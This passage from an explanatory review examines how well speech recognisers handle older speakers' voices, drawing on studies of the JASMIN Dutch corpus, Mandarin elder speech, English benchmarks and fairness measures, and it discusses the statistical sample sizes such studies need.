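The researchers then adapted the recogniser to each justice's voice using about 300 utterances. This reduced the gap between justices and advocates from 11.4 to 8.7 percentage points and made errors rise more slowly with age. One woman's error rate rose from 61.5% at age 66 to 73.9% at 74 without adaptation, but only from 43.3% to 49.0% with it. The recogniser had been trained on only 13 hours of women's speech, which may explain why adaptation helped her so much. For the oldest justice, a man, adaptation reduced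 the increase in error rate between ages 79 and 87 only from 5.8 points to 4.1.

Ageing also affected the justices in different ways. In his thesis, Vipperla compared recordings of five of the men made about eight years apart and listed the speech sounds whose recognition had fallen by more than 10%. One man's list had eight sounds, two had three each, and no sound was on more than three of the five lists. So there is no single "older" pronunciation that a recogniser could learn from a few people.

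### How a shortage leads to errors

A simplified example shows why a change in speech causes errors when the training data contain few examples of it. Suppose a recogniser separates the vowels in "bed" and "bad" using only the lowest formant. In invented figures for younger speakers, that formant averages 500 Hz for "bed" and 700 Hz for "bad", each with a standard deviation of 50 Hz. If both vowels are equally common, the best dividing line is 600 Hz, and the recogniser misidentifies 2.3% of these speakers' vowels.

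Suppose older speakers' vowels have moved closer together, so that "bad" averages 640 Hz while "bed" stays at 500 Hz. With the line at 600 Hz, the recogniser labels 21% of older speakers' "bad" vowels as "bed", and its error rate across both vowels is 11.7%. Moving the line to 570 Hz would cut the error rate for older speakers to 8.1% but raise it for younger speakers from 2.3% to 4.3%.

Whether training moves the line depends on how many recordings come from each group. Standard training reduces the average error over the whole corpus, so each group counts in proportion to its share. If *p* is the older speakers' share, then:

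change in average error = *p* × (change for older speakers) + (1 − *p*) × (change for everyone else)

Suppose a change to the model cuts older speakers' error rate by 10 percentage points and raises everyone else's by 0.3 points. If older speakers supply 2% of the training speech, the average error rate changes by 0.02 × (−10) + 0.98 × 0.3, or about +0.09 points. Because the average gets worse, training won't keep the change, despite the large benefit to older speakers. If they supply 5%, the average falls by about 0.2 points and training keeps the change. The break-even share *p*, where 10*p* = 0.3(1 − *p*), is about 2.9%.

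Older speakers make up an estimated 1.2% to 8.1% of English Common Voice, which could be above or below that threshold. People in their eighties and nineties make up 0.16%, so a change that improved results for them by 10 points would improve the training average only if it worsened results for everyone else by less than about 0.016 points.

A large model may be able to serve both groups, contrary to the example's assumption that helping one must hurt the other. Vipperla could use other features of a recording to sort speakers by age group with reasonable accuracy, especially men. A model that learned to use these features could in effect put the line at 570 Hz for an older speaker and at 600 Hz for a younger one. Having enough different older voices in the corpus would then matter more than their share of it. In a corpus as large as Whisper's 680,000 hours, even 0.16% would be about 1,100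 hours.

Real training also makes a long series of small adjustments instead of accepting or rejecting large changes, and it reduces a penalty related to word errors, not the word error rate itself. The example therefore can't give a minimum share for a real corpus.

### Is some older speech harder for anyone to understand?

In the vowel example, even the best line for older speakers misclassified 8.1% of vowels, against 2.3% for younger speakers, because the older speakers' two vowels overlapped more. More recordings wouldn't remove that overlap, although the surrounding words might help a recogniser choose correctly. If real speech works like this, part of the age gap comes from the speech itself and would remain even with plenty of data.

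Some results fit this explanation. Vipperla's Japanese recogniser was trained on similar numbers of younger and older speakers, and both groups read the same test sentences, yet an age gap of 4.5 percentage points remained. The gap was 7.7 points for men and 1.4 for women. But training on similar numbers of speakers doesn't prove that the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a recogniser that applies one model of speech to everyone may still be a compromise between the groups.

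Vipperla describes a 1989 experiment by Shuey in which human listeners wrote down short words that younger and older people read inside a fixed sentence. The listeners made significantly more errors with the older speakers. Since the fixed sentence gave them little help in guessing the word, this is fairly direct evidence that some older speech is less clear. In everyday conversation, context might make up for much of the difference.

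Moreno–Torres and Nava also tested human listeners, playing 78 people single syllables spoken by one younger and one middle-aged man against background chatter. The listeners recognised the two men's syllables equally well overall, but heard the younger man's consonants more accurately in some respects and the middle-aged man's vowels more accurately. Neither man was old, and with only one speaker of each age, the differences may reflect the individuals rather than their ages.

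To tell how much of an age gap in recognition errors comes from unclear speech, researchers would need people and recognisers to transcribe the same recordings of younger and older speakers. A human error rate from another corpus is not a substitute. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) notes that people have mistaken the human rate of 5.1–5.9% on one collection of English conversations for a general standard. The study found no earlier estimate of the human rate for interviews in which people recall their past, so it set out to produce one.

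The choice of listeners would also matter. Those in the Spanish experiment were all aged 18 to 34. Young adults may talk mostly to people their own age, so if they misunderstand an 85-year-old, lack of practice could be part of the cause. Including listeners who talk with very old people every day, such as care workers, would help to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of unclear speech.

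## How much worse is recognition for older speakers?

A fair comparison would test the same recogniser on similar recordings of older and younger people. The Supreme Court study came close to this in 2008 and found a recognition gap of 11.4 percentage points between the justices and younger advocates. Other early work set the boundary between young and old much lower. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Feng, Kudina and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 study of Arabic that found fewer errors for speakers under 30 than for speakers over 30. Because that study grouped everyone over 30 together, it doesn't show how well a recogniser would understand an 80-year-old.

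Much of the detailed evidence since then comes from one collection of Dutch recordings, JASMIN. Several research groups have tested different recognisers on it, which makes it possible to see how the age gap changes as the technology improves.

### The JASMIN recordings

JASMIN extends the Spoken Dutch Corpus, whose speakers were 18 to 65. It adds children, teenagers, people over 65 and people who speak Dutch as a second language. Most speakers read a text aloud and had an unscripted conversation with a computer.

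The older speakers from the Netherlands are much older than those in most corpora. In the bachelor's thesis *How do ASR systems of Google and Microsoft compare when recognizing Dutch*, de Valck (2024) counted 44 women and 23 men aged 59 to 96, with an average age of 79, although other researchers describe the group as 65 and over. These speakers supply about ten hours of speech. Another 37 older speakers come from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

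JASMIN's main weakness is that it has no native speakers between their late teens and about 60. Studies that use it therefore usually compare older people with teenagers aged 12 to 16. Unless otherwise stated, the age gaps below are between these two groups.

### Older speakers and teenagers

Feng, Kudina and colleagues trained a recogniser on the Spoken Dutch Corpus and tested it on JASMIN. In *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition* (2023), Feng, Halpern and colleagues then tested two newer designs. One was a hybrid, in which a neural network identifies the sounds and separate components handle pronunciation and word order. The other was end-to-end, in which one network handles most of the conversion from sound to text. Both learned from 423 hours of speech by people aged 18 to 65, so the teenagers and almost all the older speakers were outside the age range of the training data.

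In *Uncovering Bias in ASR Systems*, Fuckner, Horsman and colleagues (2023) tested two recognisers trained on far more speech, Whisper large-v2 and a version of wav2vec 2.0. The table gives word error rates for all five recognisers, with age gaps in percentage points.

| Recogniser | Reading: older | Reading: teenagers | Age gap | Conversation: older | Conversation: teenagers | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
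| Hybrid (2021) | 24.2% | 18.4% | 5.8 | 39.5% | 35.3% | 4.2 |
| Hybrid (2023) | 18.6% | 14.0% | 4.6 | 30.6% | 22.8% | 7.8 |
| End-to-end (2023) | 20.0% | 16.1% | 3.9 | 30.7% | 22.5% | 8.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.0 | 25.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.7% | 8.0% | 0.7 | 19.6% | 13.3% | 6.3 |

Whisper made far fewer errors than the earlier recognisers, and its age gap in read speech was close to zero. But its gap in conversation was 6.3 points, not much smaller than the 2023 hybrid's 7.8 points. Whisper's relative gap in conversation was larger, as it made 47% more errors for older speakers than for teenagers, compared with 34% more for the hybrid. The conversation gaps in the last four rows were all statistically significant. The read-speech gaps were significant for the two 2023 systems trained on the Spoken Dutch Corpus, but not for wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper.

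The last two rows aren't perfectly comparable with the others, because Fuckner and colleagues pooled speakers from the Netherlands and Flanders. This probably makes little difference. If we weight their Whisper figures for the Dutch regions by number of speakers, the gaps are about 0.5 points in read speech and 7 in conversation.

Children usually had the highest error rates when reading, but older people did about as badly in conversation. The 2023 hybrid's conversation error rate was 30.6% for older speakers and 30.0% for children, while Whisper's rates were 19.6% and 16.9%. Feng and colleagues rank children last overall, although older speakers did slightly worse in their conversation results. The researchers suggest that people vary more in pronunciation and word choice when they haven't prepared what to say. The conversation figures are more relevant to someone using a voice assistant.

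A larger test shows that the gap in read speech hasn't gone away. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) used JASMIN to test nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and three they had trained themselves. All twelve did significantly worse with older Dutch speakers than with teenagers in read speech, and eleven did in conversation. The exception was NVIDIA's NeMo, which was one of the two weakest systems overall, so its lack of a significant gap isn't evidence that it works well.

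Whisper large-v2 was among the twelve, yet Fuckner and colleagues had found no significant gap in read speech with the same model. The two groups used different statistical tests. Fuckner and colleagues also gave Whisper recordings several minutes long, whereas Zhang and colleagues cut the speech into single utterances. When Zhang and colleagues rejoined the utterances, Whisper large-v2's average error rate fell by 12.2 percentage points, probably because the model could use more of the surrounding words. Zhang and colleagues point out that short clips are closer to what a voice assistant handles, which is one turn at a time.

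Newer versions of a recogniser don't always help. Zhang and colleagues tested Microsoft's Dutch recogniser in June 2024 and again in July 2025. The later version did worse in 19 of 20 combinations of speaker group and kind of speech, and the differences between age groups hardly changed.

In JASMIN, error rates differ more between native and non-native speakers of Dutch than between age groups. With the 2023 hybrid, the error rate in read speech was 23.1 points higher for people who spoke Dutch as a second language than for native speakers.

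### Region and sex

The age gap differs greatly between regions, which the average doesn't show. The next table gives the gap within each region, calculated from the error rates that Feng and colleagues published for their 2023 hybrid system and Fuckner and colleagues published for Whisper. A negative number means that the error rate was lower for older people than for teenagers from the same region.

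| Region | Older speakers | Hybrid: reading | Hybrid: conversation | Whisper: reading | Whisper: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 18 | 3.2 | 6.4 | −3.0 | 7.3 |
| Transitional | 17 | 3.3 | 9.6 | −0.1 | 12.9 |
| North | 17 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 5.3 |
| South | 16 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| Flanders | 37 | −7.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

The figures for the transitional region, which lies between the west and the outer regions, are unreliable because JASMIN has only four teenagers from there. Those for the other regions are fairly clear. Both systems made many more errors on older southerners than on southern teenagers. In the north, older people's read speech had slightly fewer recognition errors than teenagers'. Whisper's small overall gap in read speech comes mostly from the south, but its gap in conversation appears in every region.

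Dialect probably explains much of this. Feng and colleagues (2021) found that error rates for older readers differed by about 19 points between the best and worst Dutch regions, compared with about 6 for teenagers and 5 for children. They conclude that older people tend to have stronger regional accents. Their recogniser had particular trouble with the throaty Dutch "g" in the south, where people pronounce it differently. If older northerners have aged as much as older southerners, ageing alone can't explain an 11-point gap in one region and none in the other.

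Zhang and colleagues found significant regional differences in how well all twelve systems they tested recognised older Dutch speakers reading aloud, with the highest error rates for southerners. The regional differences among Dutch children and teenagers were small. In de Valck's tests, Google's error rate was 34.8% for older people from Limburg, in the south, and 23.6% for those from Overijssel, in the east. Microsoft's rates were 24.9% and 17.4%.

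The measured age gap depends heavily on which group older speakers are compared with. The 2023 hybrid, which was trained without Flemish speech, had an error rate of 22.5% for older Flemish readers and 30.1% for Flemish teenagers. The age gap is therefore negative, even though 22.5% is a high error rate.

Both systems made more errors on older men than on older women. The hybrid's error rates were 22.0% for men and 16.9% for women in read speech, and 33.8% and 28.7% in conversation. The end-to-end system had similar differences, of 5.3 points in read speech and 6.5 in conversation. Those differences were statistically significant. The hybrid's were not, which is unsurprising with just 23 men. The difference between the sexes was smaller among teenagers, so the gap between teenagers and older speakers was wider for males. In read speech on the hybrid, that gap was 6.7 points for males and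 4.1 for females.

About two thirds of the older Dutch speakers are women, while the teenagers are split almost evenly. Giving men and women equal weight raises the hybrid's overall gap from 4.6 to 5.4 points in read speech and from 7.8 to 8.5 in conversation.

Error rates among older speakers vary widely by region and sex. The hybrid's error rate in read speech was 12.6% for older women from the north and 29.3% for older men from the south. Those groups have only 13 and 6 people, so the exact figures could easily differ in another sample. Still, the difference of almost 17 points is more than three times the average gap between older people and teenagers.

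### From the sixties to the nineties

Feng and colleagues write in both studies that recognition is worse, especially for people over 75, and they attribute this to less precise articulation. The evidence is thin, since neither study compares error rates above and below 75. For the 2021 study, they listened to some of the older speakers whose error rates in read speech were above 50%, found the speech poorly articulated, and suggested that being over 75 might be the reason.

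De Valck breaks down the results for older Dutch speakers by decade of age, averaging read speech and conversation. Google's error rate was 21.9% for people in their sixties, 27.2% for those in their seventies, 27.4% for those in their eighties and 35.8% for those in their nineties. Microsoft's rates for the same groups were 15.6%, 19.3%, 19.6% and 26.2%. Both systems' error rates were over 60% higher for people in their nineties than for those in their sixties.

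There is no sign of a sudden change at 75. The increases come between speakers in their sixties and seventies, and between those in their eighties and nineties. But the oldest group had only seven people, and the others had 15 to 20 each. A few more southern men in one age group than in another could produce a difference of several points, and the thesis doesn't adjust for region or sex.

A Mandarin corpus, *WildElder*, gives some support for a steep rise in recognition errors at the oldest ages. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 619 online videos by searching for phrases such as "80 years old" and "nursing home" and for channels run by older people. Annotators cut the videos into utterances, transcribed them and removed clips with other speakers, loud music, overlapping voices or severe distortion. That left 33.7 hours of speech on subjects from family life to science.

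The annotators had to estimate each speaker's age from titles, channel profiles, on-screen text, what people said about themselves, and how they looked and sounded. Relying partly on voice could exaggerate the link between age and recognition errors, because annotators might assign someone with a weak, unclear voice to an older group.

Wang and colleagues took a recogniser trained on a large Mandarin corpus, fine-tuned it on part of WildElder and tested it on different speakers. The character error rate was 13.5% overall, 10.4% for women and 16.9% for men.

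| Estimated age | Sentences | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 1,477 | 12.9% |
| 75–80 | 383 | 16.2% |
| 80–85 | 380 | 12.8% |
| 85–90 | 130 | 20.1% |
| 90–95 | 30 | 24.4% |

Wang and colleagues describe the error rate as relatively stable from 70 to 85 and much higher after that. The rate for ages 75–80 doesn't fit that description well, because it is more than three points above the rates on either side. The rise after 85 is larger but is based on little speech. The 30 sentences from people aged 90–95 contain only 254 characters, with about 62 errors, and could come from very few people. Wang and colleagues also don't give the proportion of men in each age group, which matters because men's error rate is 6.5 points higher than women's.

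In both the Dutch and Mandarin results, speech recognition makes the most errors on people in their nineties, which a single "65 and over" category conceals. The results don't establish how large the increase is. The speakers in both were well enough to take part in a recording or appear in a video, so error rates for all people of that age could be higher.

### Comparisons with other adults

Teenagers are an odd standard for judging how well a system serves older adults. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) compares JASMIN's older readers with adults from the Spoken Dutch Corpus instead. The best recogniser in the paper, trained on other recordings from that corpus, had an error rate of 6.9% for adults reading broadcast news and 25.7% for the older readers. This gap of 18.8 percentage points is far larger than in any of the comparisons with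 teenagers.

Much of that difference may not be due to age. The adult test recordings came from the same corpus as the training data, while the older speakers' recordings came from JASMIN and had different texts and recording conditions. The error rate for JASMIN's teenagers was 18.4%, 11.5 points higher than for the adults. Teenagers' voices also differ from adults', but the change of corpus probably accounts for much of that gap. The error rate for older readers was another 7.3 points higher than for the teenagers.

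A second result from Patel and colleagues shows how misleading a comparison across corpora can be. They tested a small version of Whisper that they hadn't trained on either corpus. It made errors on 54.1% of words in adults' telephone conversations and on 50.9% in older people's conversations with a computer. Telephone calls are hard to transcribe at any age, so the lower error rate doesn't show that older people are easier to understand.

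The same caution applies to the most recent large test, in *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Tu and colleagues collected about ten hours each of older people's English and Chinese speech from YouTube. They chose mainly spontaneous conversation and preferred recent videos, which the recognisers were less likely to have been trained on. Professional annotators transcribed the speech. The paper doesn't give the speakers' ages or include a matching set of younger adults, so its results show how well current systems recognise older people's speech, but not how that compares with younger adults.

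The benchmark includes videos on twelve subjects, such as medicine, law and online shopping. For seven of the systems, the table compares error rates for older speakers with the lowest and highest rates across those subjects. The figures are word error rates for English and character error rates for Chinese.

| System | Older, English | Twelve subjects, English | Older, Chinese | Twelve subjects, Chinese |
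|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 13.5% | 5.0–9.1% | 10.4% | 1.8–10.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 15.0% | 5.1–10.6% | 9.1% | 1.6–9.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 15.7% | 6.1–10.9% | 12.9% | 2.7–11.9% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 16.7% | 5.7–13.6% | 21.2% | 5.9–17.2% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 17.8% | 5.6–17.0% | 49.2% | 20.3–38.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 19.7% | 5.8–13.3% | 26.0% | 4.8–18.4% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 36.9% | 9.8–35.1% | 36.0% | 7.1–29.6% |

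Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for older English speakers, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had the lowest for older Chinese speakers. All seven systems in English, and six of the seven in Chinese, made more errors on older people's speech than on videos about any of the twelve subjects. This is consistent with an age gap, but the subject videos may contain more prepared speech and better recordings, and some of their speakers may also be over 65.

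The choice of system also made a large difference. GPT-4o Transcribe made nearly three times as many errors on older English speakers as Qwen3-ASR-1.7B did. It also had a high error rate on other English speech, including 35.1% on videos about online shopping. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate was 24.3% for the benchmark's Scottish speakers, almost 11 points higher than for older English speakers.

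## Why do some studies find no gap?

Several studies of English have found that speech systems understand older speakers no worse than younger ones, and some have found that they understand them better. In these studies, the oldest age group started somewhere between 46 and 60, and most of the studies used short, prompted recordings. The Dutch studies, by contrast, tested people with an average age of 79, some of them in unscripted conversation.

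### Studies in which the oldest group did as well or better

In *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset*, Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues (2024) tested a version of wav2vec 2.0 on 572 people in the United States who read out music requests such as "play louder". A second model worked out from each transcript what the person wanted. A request succeeded only if this model got the action and every detail right, including any song title or artist's name. The recogniser's word error rate was 2.5%, but 11% of requests failed. The failure rate was 24% for requests to play particular music and 1% for everything else.

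The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose with age. Compared with people aged 17–28, they were 1.11 times as high for those aged 29–41, 1.48 times for those aged 42–54 and 1.70 times for those aged 55–100. If the system handled 88% of the young adults' requests correctly, an odds ratio of 1.70 would mean about 93% for the oldest group.

Part of this advantage came from dialect. The odds of success were about three times as high for native speakers from each American region as for people who had grown up in Asia. According to the published breakdown, non-native speakers made about 21% of the 17–28 group's recordings but only 5% of the 55–100 group's. This lowered the young adults' average for reasons unrelated to age.

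Herron and colleagues say that some age and gender effects in the study by Sekkat and colleagues vanished once the analysis controlled for other traits. In the main results, that happened only with gender. When Sekkat and colleagues put dialect and age into the same model, the differences between age groups remained statistically significant, although dialect accounted for some of them. One age difference did disappear without such controls, as children did no worse than young adults on simple commands that contained no song or artist names.

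Success rose with age among native speakers, but among non-native speakers it was higher for younger people. This reversal is very uncertain because the non-native recordings in the 55–100 group probably came from about three people.

A later study of the same collection, *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026), found no clear advantage for the oldest group. It tested two models that write phonetic symbols instead of words, and averaged the results by speaker. People aged 42–54 had a significantly lower error rate than those aged 17–28, but the 55–100 group did not differ significantly from any other. In two other English collections, the only significant age effect was a higher error rate for the youngest speakers in one. The study scored the models' output against phonetic symbols generated automatically from written transcripts,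 so an accurately transcribed regional pronunciation could count as an error.

*Unveiling Biases while Embracing Sustainability* (Kulkarni, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of Whisper and a multilingual recogniser from Meta. All five made fewer errors on older age groups than on people in their teens and twenties. One test set, Artie Bias, has 1,712 clips of people reading sentences for Common Voice, 1,431 of them from men. Its oldest age group is "60 and over". The other set has 1,053 clips from videos that people recorded of themselves. Every speaker in these clips said the same text, although the paper calls the speech spontaneous. The speakers had accents from the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico, and the paper reports results for age and accent separately, so accent could explain part of the age difference if the younger speakers more often had non-US accents.

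Whether the Fair-speech dataset shows an age gap depends on the recogniser. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the dataset for *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* by paying 593 people in the United States to record commands in their own words, using broad prompts such as how they would search for a song. The table gives word error rates for a Meta recogniser trained on social media videos and for Whisper large-v2.

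| Age | Speakers | Meta recogniser | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 | 84 | 3.79% | 4.46% |
| 23–30 | 95 | 4.13% | 4.62% |
| 31–45 | 285 | 5.16% | 7.48% |
| 46–65 | 129 | 4.62% | 3.65% |

Whisper made the fewest errors on the oldest group. For Meta's recogniser, however, Veliche and colleagues estimated that the oldest group's error rate was 1.31 times the youngest group's (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.60), after allowing for differences between individual speakers.

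Herron and colleagues doubted that age caused any of these differences. Voices change little in middle age, so a peak in errors at 31–45 suggested that this group differed in some other way. They tested Whisper-medium and two versions of wav2vec 2.0, leaving out noisy recordings and people with extreme error rates. At first, the recognisers again made the most errors on the 31–45 group. When the researchers compared only groups that differed in age but had the same gender, ethnicity, first language and income level, the age differences disappeared. All three recognisers still made more errors on Black speakers.

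Matching on so many traits leaves few people to compare. Four age groups, two genders, seven ethnic categories and three income levels make 168 combinations, with an average of 3.5 speakers in each, even before dividing them by first language. The matched comparison could easily have missed a moderate age effect. It also doesn't cover people over 65, because Veliche and colleagues dropped their "66 and over" group, which had too few speakers.

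### One benchmark, two very different results

Tay and colleagues used their benchmark, WildASR, to test seven systems on older speakers of English and Chinese. The results seem to show both a negligible problem and a severe one.

| System | Older English speakers, word error rate | Older Chinese speakers, character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large V3 | 0.2% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7% | 41.4% |
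| Scribe V1 | 0.8% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 1.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| Nova 2 | 2.9% | 51.6% |

The recordings of older English speakers and older Chinese speakers differ in much more than language, so we can't conclude from them that recognisers understand the first group almost perfectly and the second very badly.

| | English set | Chinese set |
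|---|---|---|
| Source | GLOBE, a corpus for speech synthesis | SeniorTalk |
| Speakers' ages | 50 and over | 75 and over |
| Kind of speech | Not stated | Conversation |
| Number of clips | 300 | 1,000 |
| Average clip length | 5.9 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Unit of error | Words | Characters |

Corpora for speech synthesis usually consist of clear recordings of people reading, although Tay and colleagues don't say whether these clips are like that. The seven systems averaged an error rate of 1.3% on the clips, compared with 4.1% on ordinary read English. Ageing is unlikely to cut errors by two-thirds, so the difference probably comes from the recordings.

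In Chinese, the average error rate was 7.8% for ordinary read speech, 14.6% for ordinary conversation and 39.5% for older speakers' conversation. The two kinds of conversation differ by about 25 percentage points. Age may explain some of this, but clip length probably matters too, because very short clips cause many errors at any age. The ordinary Chinese clips, read and conversational together, averaged 10.4 seconds, about five times as long as the older speakers' clips.

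The systems also had high error rates on other Chinese speakers in WildASR. Four of the seven systems made more errors on people with regional Mandarin accents, whom Tay and colleagues did not choose for their age, than on the older speakers. Qwen2-Audio was an exception, with an error rate of 7.5% for regional accents and 18.6% for older speakers. Tay and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio did best in Chinese because its training data covered the language more broadly.

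The wording of the instruction also affected error rates. When Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same request to transcribe a recording, the standard deviation of its error rate was 8.3 percentage points for older Chinese speakers and at most 0.6 points for the English sets.

Language alone can't explain the contrast either, because the contrast largely disappears when the recordings in both languages come from similar sources. Tu and colleagues used mainly spontaneous speech from YouTube for both. On their recordings, GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate for older speakers was 36–37% in both languages, compared with 1.1% for English and 36.0% for Chinese in WildASR. Whisper Large V3's error rate was also far higher than in WildASR for English, but lower for Chinese. The different units of error can't explain why the English rates were so much higher.

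People could understand most of the speech in WildASR: human annotators who transcribed samples from it had an average error rate of 4.7%, although there is no separate figure for the older Chinese speakers. To measure the effect of age, researchers would need recordings of younger Chinese adults in conversation, cut into equally short clips, and for English, recordings of people over 75 talking freely.

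### Who takes part and what they say

A study could miss a gap if its older group starts at too young an age. *kNN For Whisper And Its Effect On Bias And Speaker Adaptation* (2024) reports that, on the Dutch part of Common Voice, Whisper large-v3 did worst on people in their teens and seventies and best on people in their fifties. A single group of people aged 50 and over would combine the best result with one of the worst. If most of the group's recordings came from people in their fifties, Whisper might do better on it than on younger adults.

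Volunteers may also be healthier than other people their age. In the earlier example, where one older person in ten had a condition that affects speech, the age gap was 4.8 points. If people with these conditions make up only one in fifty of the older volunteers in a study, the measured gap is 2.6 points.

Removing unusual speakers can have the same effect. Herron and colleagues excluded people whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the average. Some of the rates were above 100%, and Herron and colleagues argue that an extreme result may reflect something peculiar to one person. Among older speakers, though, extreme results may come from people who have had a stroke or have Parkinson's disease. Suppose 97 older people have an error rate of 12% and three have 90%. The rule would remove those three and lower the group's average from 14.3% to 12%. If younger adults average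 10%, the age gap would fall from 4.3 points to 2.

Fixed texts remove differences in vocabulary, grammar and hesitation. This helps researchers study the voice alone, but it doesn't show how well a system recognises what people would actually say. Sekkat and colleagues acknowledge that recognisers do worse on spontaneous speech and that the drop in accuracy may differ between groups. They also argue that people have few ways to ask for a song, so vocabulary matters less for music requests than for conversation. In the Dutch tests, Whisper's age gap was much larger in conversation than in reading.

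Researchers face a similar choice about recording quality. Participants in the Sonos study recorded their requests close to the microphone in quiet conditions, so background noise would not be mistaken for an effect of age. But if older people more often use old devices or speak from across a room, uniform recordings will hide a problem they have in daily life. If recording quality varies and nobody measures it, researchers may attribute the effect of a poor microphone to the speaker's age.

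The gap a study finds can depend heavily on its corpus, as a comparison of men and women shows. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found that the error rates of men and women on Common Voice were within 12% of each other for every recogniser. On Fair-speech, one recogniser's error rate for one sex was 2.42 times its rate for the other. The paper suggests that Fair-speech's more controlled prompts make differences between voices easier to detect. Herron and colleagues point out that Fair-speech's men were also much more likely than its women to be Black, and that the gender difference largely disappears when the groups match on other traits. A study that used only one of these corpora could reach a confident but misleading conclusion.

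### How many speakers does a study need?

A large number of recordings can make a result seem more certain than it is. The 55–100 group in the Sonos test set supplied about 9,900 recordings, but they probably came from only about 50 people. Sekkat and colleagues treated each recording as independent, arguing that a more complex analysis would bring little improvement. But two recordings of the same person tend to be more alike than recordings of two different people. A standard formula estimates how many independent recordings a set is worth:

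effective number = total recordings / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of recordings per person and ρ is the correlation between recordings of the same person. With 190 recordings per person and a modest correlation of 0.05, the 9,900 recordings carry about as much information as 950 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation makes the margin of error about a third of its correct size.

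Comparing speakers' average error rates avoids this problem. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers that such a comparison needs in each group:

*n* > 2(*z*α + *z*β)²σ² / δ²

Here, δ is the gap the study is designed to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The value of *z*α depends on how strict the test is. For 95% confidence in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, it is 1.96. The value of *z*β depends on the study's power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap of size δ. For 80% power, it is 0.84.

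Herron and colleagues use a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, based on their Fair-speech results. For a gap of 10 points, the calculation is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 35

A one-sided test, which can detect only higher error rates among older speakers, uses 1.645 for *z*α and needs about 28 people per group. Herron and colleagues give 35 for a one-sided test, but that is the two-sided figure. A two-sided test makes more sense here, since some studies have found lower error rates in their oldest group.

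| Age gap to detect | Speakers per group, two-sided test | Speakers per group, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 28 |
| 5 points | 140 | 110 |
| 3 points | 390 | 310 |
| 1 point | 3,500 | 2,800 |

The number of people a study needs rises quickly as the gap gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. With 35 people per group, a study would have only about a 13% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. If it found no significant difference, readers would learn very little about whether such a gap exists.

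Recording each person for longer makes that person's error rate more precise but doesn't remove the real differences between people. Those differences may be larger among older speakers than among the younger people in Fair-speech. If the standard deviation were 20 points, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 63 people per group, and a 3-point gap about 700.

The oldest speakers are usually the hardest to study because samples of them are so small. De Valck had seven Dutch speakers in their nineties. With a standard deviation of 15 points, comparing seven people with a group of 20 would reliably detect only a gap of about 18 points or more. He found that Google's error rate was 8.4 points higher for people in their nineties than for people in their eighties.

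Controlling for other traits requires even more people. Two age groups, two sexes and six regions make 24 combinations, so having 35 speakers in each would require 840 people. A statistical model that adjusts for sex and region can use fewer, but the simplest version assumes that age has the same effect in every region, which the Dutch results suggest is not true.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

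Patel and colleagues also used the JASMIN recordings to compare ways of measuring bias. One measure takes a group's error rate and subtracts that of a "norm" group, in this case adults from the Spoken Dutch Corpus. Another subtracts the lowest error rate of any group, which was that of native-speaking teenagers. Each measure has a relative version, which divides the difference by the comparison group's error rate.

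The table shows all four applied to older people's conversations with a computer. It compares the small version of Whisper before and after Patel and colleagues fine-tuned it on the Spoken Dutch Corpus.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Older speakers' word error rate | 50.9% | 43.9% |
| Norm group's word error rate | 54.1% | 22.7% |
| Teenagers' word error rate | 40.6% | 37.6% |
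| Gap from norm group | −3.2 points | +21.2 points |
| Gap from teenagers | +10.3 points | +6.3 points |
| Relative gap from norm group | −6% | +93% |
| Relative gap from teenagers | +25% | +17% |

Fine-tuning reduced older speakers' error rate by 7 points. The system also became fairer when older speakers were compared with the teenagers, but their slight advantage over the norm group became a large disadvantage because the norm group's error rate fell by more than half. The norm group's recordings were telephone conversations from the same corpus as the new training data, so its larger improvement isn't simply an effect of age.

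A system can also score well on fairness by working badly for everyone. Patel and colleagues calculated an overall bias score for conversation by averaging the gaps between the norm group and five other groups: children, teenagers, older adults, and two groups of non-native speakers. The small Whisper model scored 1.6 points before fine-tuning and the best system they had trained themselves scored 21.5, so Whisper was far less biased by this measure. But the other system made fewer errors on all five groups, and its error rate for older speakers was 37.2%, compared with Whisper's 50.9%.

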